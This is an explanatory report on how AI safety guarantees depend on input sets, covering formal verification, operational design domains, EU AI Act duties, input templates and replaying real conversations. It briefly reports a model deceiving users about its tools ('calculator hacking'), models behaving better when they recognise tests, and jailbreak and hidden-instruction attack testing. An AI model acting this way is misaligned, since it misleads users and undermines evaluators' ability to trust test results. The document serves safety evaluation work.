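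Proving a property separately for each prompt on a list guarantees it for the whole list. With 32 prompts running at once, BEAVER took an average of four to five seconds per prompt on insecure code and toxicity. At that rate, it could verify all 100,000 strings of the robot-question grammar in five or six days if the replies were equally short. This would give a worst-case guarantee over those strings that also accounts for the randomness of the answers, but it would not cover wordings outside the grammar.

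To draw conclusions about prompts they haven't verified, researchers take a sample of prompts and verify each one in it. This can distinguish a model that sometimes fails on every wording from one that always fails on some wordings, which a test that draws one answer per prompt can't do. *BEAVER* reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in its privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models.

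Chaudhary and colleagues did something similar in Lumos, their language for describing prompt distributions. They took ten requests for email addresses, added random jailbreak prefixes, drew 50 prompts for each request and ran BEAVER on every one. BEAVER gives a pair of bounds for each prompt instead of a pass or fail, so they averaged the bounds and added a statistical margin (the empirical Bernstein method) for the prompts they hadn't drawn. Across the ten requests, the chance of keeping the address private averaged between 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 3B and between 52% and 76% for Qwen3 4B. The 24% leak rate in the previous section comes from Qwen3 4B's upper bound of 76%.

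Fifty prompts is a small sample for this method, which adds a margin of about 21 percentage points on each side even when every prompt gives identical bounds. Qwen's average interval is narrower than the two margins combined (about 42 points), which is possible only if many of the ten intervals were cut off at 0% or 100%. So Qwen probably protected some addresses almost always and leaked others almost always, and the average describes neither group well.

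In an ordinary test with one answer per prompt, however, both models kept the address private 94% to 99% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that this test used the models' default settings, which favour probable tokens, while BEAVER counts every possible response. That may not be the whole explanation, because in *BEAVER*'s own privacy test, changing these settings altered the verdict on at most six of 300 prompts for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Until somebody resolves the difference, the 24% is better read as describing the model's raw probabilities than as the leak rate users would encounter.

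## How can the set be matched to what a deployed model receives?

A guarantee that a model's output is acceptable for every input in S helps an operator only if the inputs that arrive are in S or the operator can recognise the others and handle them safely. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a perfect guarantee over S, but 5% of customers' messages fall outside S. Up to 5% of the chatbot's replies could then be unacceptable without contradicting the guarantee. If a check catches nine in ten of the outside messages and sends a safe fixed reply to each, the limit falls to 0.5%. But an attacker can send only messages that the check misses.

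### Stating the conditions of use

Engineers specify the conditions in which a self-driving car has to work properly, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can restrict the weather, the location, the time of day and the kind of road (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). Nobody can list every situation within those limits, so testers try to cover the essential ones. The standards ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883 set out categories for describing an ODD (both cited in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, 2026).

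Experts usually write an operational design domain (ODD) by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from data instead, which gives a bounded region that a program can check conditions against while the system runs. With either method, it is easier to check whether a car is within its ODD because the car can measure its speed and the visibility.

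Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose AI models also need operational design domains (ODDs). Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every use. Khlaaf considers assessing a general model for every conceivable task similarly intractable, and recommends a separate assessment for each intended use.

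Khlaaf's ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at risk. Assessors look for hazards in each combination. In one of Khlaaf's examples, which combines health, end users, training data and race, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because the training data underrepresented it. This is a good way to find risks, but it doesn't determine which prompts are inside the ODD. For example, "human health" could include or exclude a question about giving a person's tablets to a dog.

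*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sketches an ODD for agents, which are language models that act through tools or robots. The ODD covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect, circumstances such as the time of day, who has authorised what, and social rules such as privacy. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's intent and the institution's policies. The second checks whether the current state of the world is inside the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and allows the robot to use a dim corridor at reduced speed. The third controls the robot's movements.

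Outside the ODD, the later guarantees no longer apply, so the system restricts the plan or hands over to a person. If each layer keeps its guarantee 99% of the time, all three hold at once at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. But the second layer checks rooms and lighting, not the wording of the caregiver's sentence. The first layer handles that sentence, and Bensalem and colleagues say that turning informal intent and policies into something verifiable is an open problem.

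### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the inputs that a provider must consider depend on how the system may be used. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions that the provider gives in instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both.

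Together, the two terms describe an input set larger than the one in the instructions. If a hospital's instructions limit its chatbot to appointments but its posters read "ask me anything about your medicines", questions about doses arguably belong to the intended purpose. Asking about somebody else's tablets is predictable misuse. Once a jailbreak has circulated widely, its use is easier to foresee, so the set can grow after the provider has finished testing. No program can decide whether an input belongs to the set, and a court may decide only after something has gone wrong.

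These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The Act's disclosure rule mostly avoids having to define an input set. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, whether or not they ask, unless this is obvious. A notice at the top of every chat is much easier to verify than the model's replies to every wording of "Are you an AI?"

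### Checking each input as it arrives

An operator can also test whether each input is in S before relying on the guarantee. This is easy when a program can decide membership exactly, but if S is the set of benign requests, the test relies on a judge, which makes mistakes.

In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) try to derive S from the model by working backwards from the output. Albarghouthi's program computes r = x + 1 and must satisfy r ≤ 1, so working backwards gives x ≤ 0. Computer scientists call this the weakest precondition because it describes the largest input set for which the guarantee holds.

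Their tool, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on a network's output, such as "at least 0.95", and works back one layer at a time. It reverses the layer's activation function, then uses a least-squares approximation to reverse the multiplication by the layer's weights. At the first layer, this gives a separate condition on each input feature, such as a patient's age. When new data arrive, DeepInfer counts violations of these conditions, compares the counts with a threshold from earlier data, and labels the network's prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

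The conditions aren't true weakest preconditions. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and the output must be at least 1. The weakest precondition is 2a − b ≥ 1, which involves both features. The least-squares solution for an output of exactly 1 is a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, which the method turns into the separate conditions a ≥ 0.4 and b ≥ −0.2. The input a = 1, b = 5 meets both conditions but gives an output of −3. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the output, so the method has to be judged by its test results.

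Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks that make yes-or-no predictions from 8 to 28 numerical features. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for an earlier tool. But recall here is the share of correct predictions that the check accepts, so a check that accepts everything has perfect recall. For one diabetes network, DeepInfer accepted 33 of the 34 wrong predictions and had an F1 score of 0.874. Accepting all 153 of the network's predictions would have given a score of 0.875.

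Adding up their counts for each dataset gives this:

| Dataset | Networks | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| House prices | 4 | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Bank customers | 12 | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| German credit | 9 | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Except on house prices, the check accepted wrong predictions about as often as correct ones. The paper also gives a second set of totals, which differs from the first for many of the networks. For the same diabetes network, the second set lists 43 predictions flagged as incorrect instead of two, but the paper doesn't show how many of those flags were right. Ahmed and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. They appear to have compared totals across the 29 networks, in which case the correlation is partly due to larger datasets having more of both.

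This method would be much harder to apply to a language model. A prompt has no fixed list of numerical features, and attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no simple way to reverse them. If the method did produce a range for each coordinate of an embedding, the ranges would form a box in embedding space, which would have the embedding gap. Ahmed and colleagues suggest extracting features from text and inferring conditions on those. The conditions would apply to the features, which many prompts can share.

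Even a perfect method might not help much. The weakest precondition of a language model is the set of all prompts that get acceptable answers, and the obvious way to check whether a prompt belongs to it is to run the model and judge the answer. An operator who can do that reliably doesn't need the input set, because they can block unacceptable answers before users see them.

### An interface that accepts only members

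An operator can restrict what users enter instead of checking what they type. The simplest way is a menu. If users can only press one of eight buttons, the model can receive only eight inputs, and those inputs make up S.

A template allows more variety. One way to write it is as a regular expression, a pattern that defines an exact set of strings. For the shop's chatbot, the pattern could be:

> (hi )?(are you|is this|am i talking to) (a robot|a machine|a chatbot|a person|a human|an ai)

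The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the question mark makes the greeting optional. This gives 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 questions. BEAVER, the verifier that explores a model's possible answers, would take about three minutes to check all 36 if the replies were short.

The shop can give customers a little more freedom without enlarging S. A program can convert each message to lowercase and remove punctuation before matching it to the pattern, then pass only the cleaned text to the model. "Hi, are you a ROBOT?!" becomes "hi are you a robot", which the developer has already checked.

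The rest of the model's input has to stay fixed as well. If earlier questions stay in the chatbot's input, there are 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible sequences of five questions. Clearing the history after each answer keeps the number of possible inputs at 36, but the customer then can't ask follow-up questions. Changing the system prompt means checking all 36 again.

Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, built a tool that uses such patterns to test language models. ReLM, which they tried on GPT-2, works in three steps:

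1. It converts the regular expression into an automaton, a diagram in which every path from start to finish spells one permitted string.
2. It converts the steps between letters into steps between the model's tokens.
3. It follows the paths through the model, either in order of probability or at random.

*Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) describes the same procedure. Counting paths through the automaton also gives the size of a large set without listing its strings. ReLM uses these counts in random sampling, weighting each step by the number of strings it leads to. Without the weights, choosing the first letter by coin toss in the set {a, b, bb, bbb} would produce "a" half the time, although it is one string in four.

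Kuchnik and colleagues point out that the same string can be written as several different token sequences. GPT-2 has tokens for "The", "Th", "he" and each single letter, so it can represent "The" in four ways. Ordinary software always picks the standard one, so a guarantee over the 36 questions normally covers 36 token sequences. Someone who can send tokens directly to the model could choose others.

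ReLM can also expand a pattern to include every string within one character edit. If the allowed characters are 26 letters and a space, "are you a robot" expands to 823 strings. As with other sets built from edits, the additions include real typos but also questions with a different meaning, such as "are you a parson" from "are you a person".

Results for the original pattern may not hold for the expanded one. Kuchnik and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten subjects, and tested whether its choice depended on gender. The p-value was about 10⁻²²⁹ with the exact wording and 10⁻⁵⁴ with one-character edits. Both are overwhelming evidence of bias, but the edits reversed which gender the model favoured for art and business.

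Users lose a lot with a template this small. The 100,000-string robot-question grammar recognised fewer than half of the crowd workers' genuine questions, and a 36-string template would surely recognise fewer. Customers couldn't write in another language or explain a problem that the shop hadn't foreseen. A hospital patient might be unable to report their most important symptom.

The shop could let people type freely and send a fixed reply to anything outside the template, such as "I'm an automated assistant. Would you like to speak to a member of staff?" The chatbot would then meet its duty for every possible message, because the fixed reply discloses that it is automated. But most messages would get that reply. The shop could also store answers to the 36 questions and do without the language model. Restricted interfaces make more sense for tasks where the input has a natural form and the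 answer still needs a model, such as explaining a bill that the customer selects from a list.

### What developers' own tests cover

General-purpose chatbots have to accept free text, so their developers describe the inputs they have tested instead of restricting what users can enter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several sets of test inputs. One contains difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that existing models didn't yet handle ideally. Another contains jailbreaks that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of these came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. In other tests, simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, and attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns.

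OpenAI states that error rates on the difficult conversations don't represent average traffic. It also ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the deployed model. The results therefore come from harder inputs and a less protected system than ordinary users encounter.

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. For Claude Opus 5, it also lists child safety among the areas it evaluated. The Mythos 5.1 tests included single harmful requests, benign requests on sensitive topics, and longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, improved its handling of harm. A company that uses a different system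 prompt can't assume the same improvement.

Descriptions like these are useful for comparing models, but they give only topics and sources, so an outsider couldn't use them to decide whether the tests cover a particular prompt.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to user traffic can test a new model on messages people have already sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, they ran the same check on real traffic to see how good their predictions had been.

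When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two could be compared, the replay was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts 54% of the time. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, largely because many rates hardly changed.

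The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was the replay's imperfect copy of the real software environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Matching the users' messages is therefore not enough, because a deployed model also receives search results and other output from its tools.

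Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than written tests are, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. On three measures of test awareness, results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

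The sample still leaves out many users. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, developers who use the model through its programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and everyone who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may also use a new model differently, particularly if it has new abilities. OpenAI ran a similar replay of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks before releasing Astra. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the previous model, but OpenAI cautions that this is not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

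Researchers without private logs have to use substitutes. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is surprisingly good given the age of the conversations. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) had no usage data, so it combined existing benchmarks and weighted them largely by size. The resulting distribution is clearly specified, but there is no reason to expect people's questions to follow it.

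Simulated users are another substitute, and they may work better when the chatbot has a narrow job. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of an agent that handles the delivery of bank cards. Its developers used 4,000 real conversations to configure the simulated users and another 4,000 to check the results, with 1,000 from each of four versions of the agent. Because the agent has a single task, a few thousand conversations could plausibly include most of what customers ask.

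All this evidence concerns ordinary use, and it misses rare failures even in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including.

Replays are much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. Old conversations contain the attacks that people tried on the previous model, and attackers will look for new ones that work on its successor.

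Developers therefore test attacks separately, and the results depend on which attacks they include and how many attempts they allow. In OpenAI's own tests of malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested Astra on 1,810 of them. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, but neither result puts a limit on how successful attacks outside the two collections could be.
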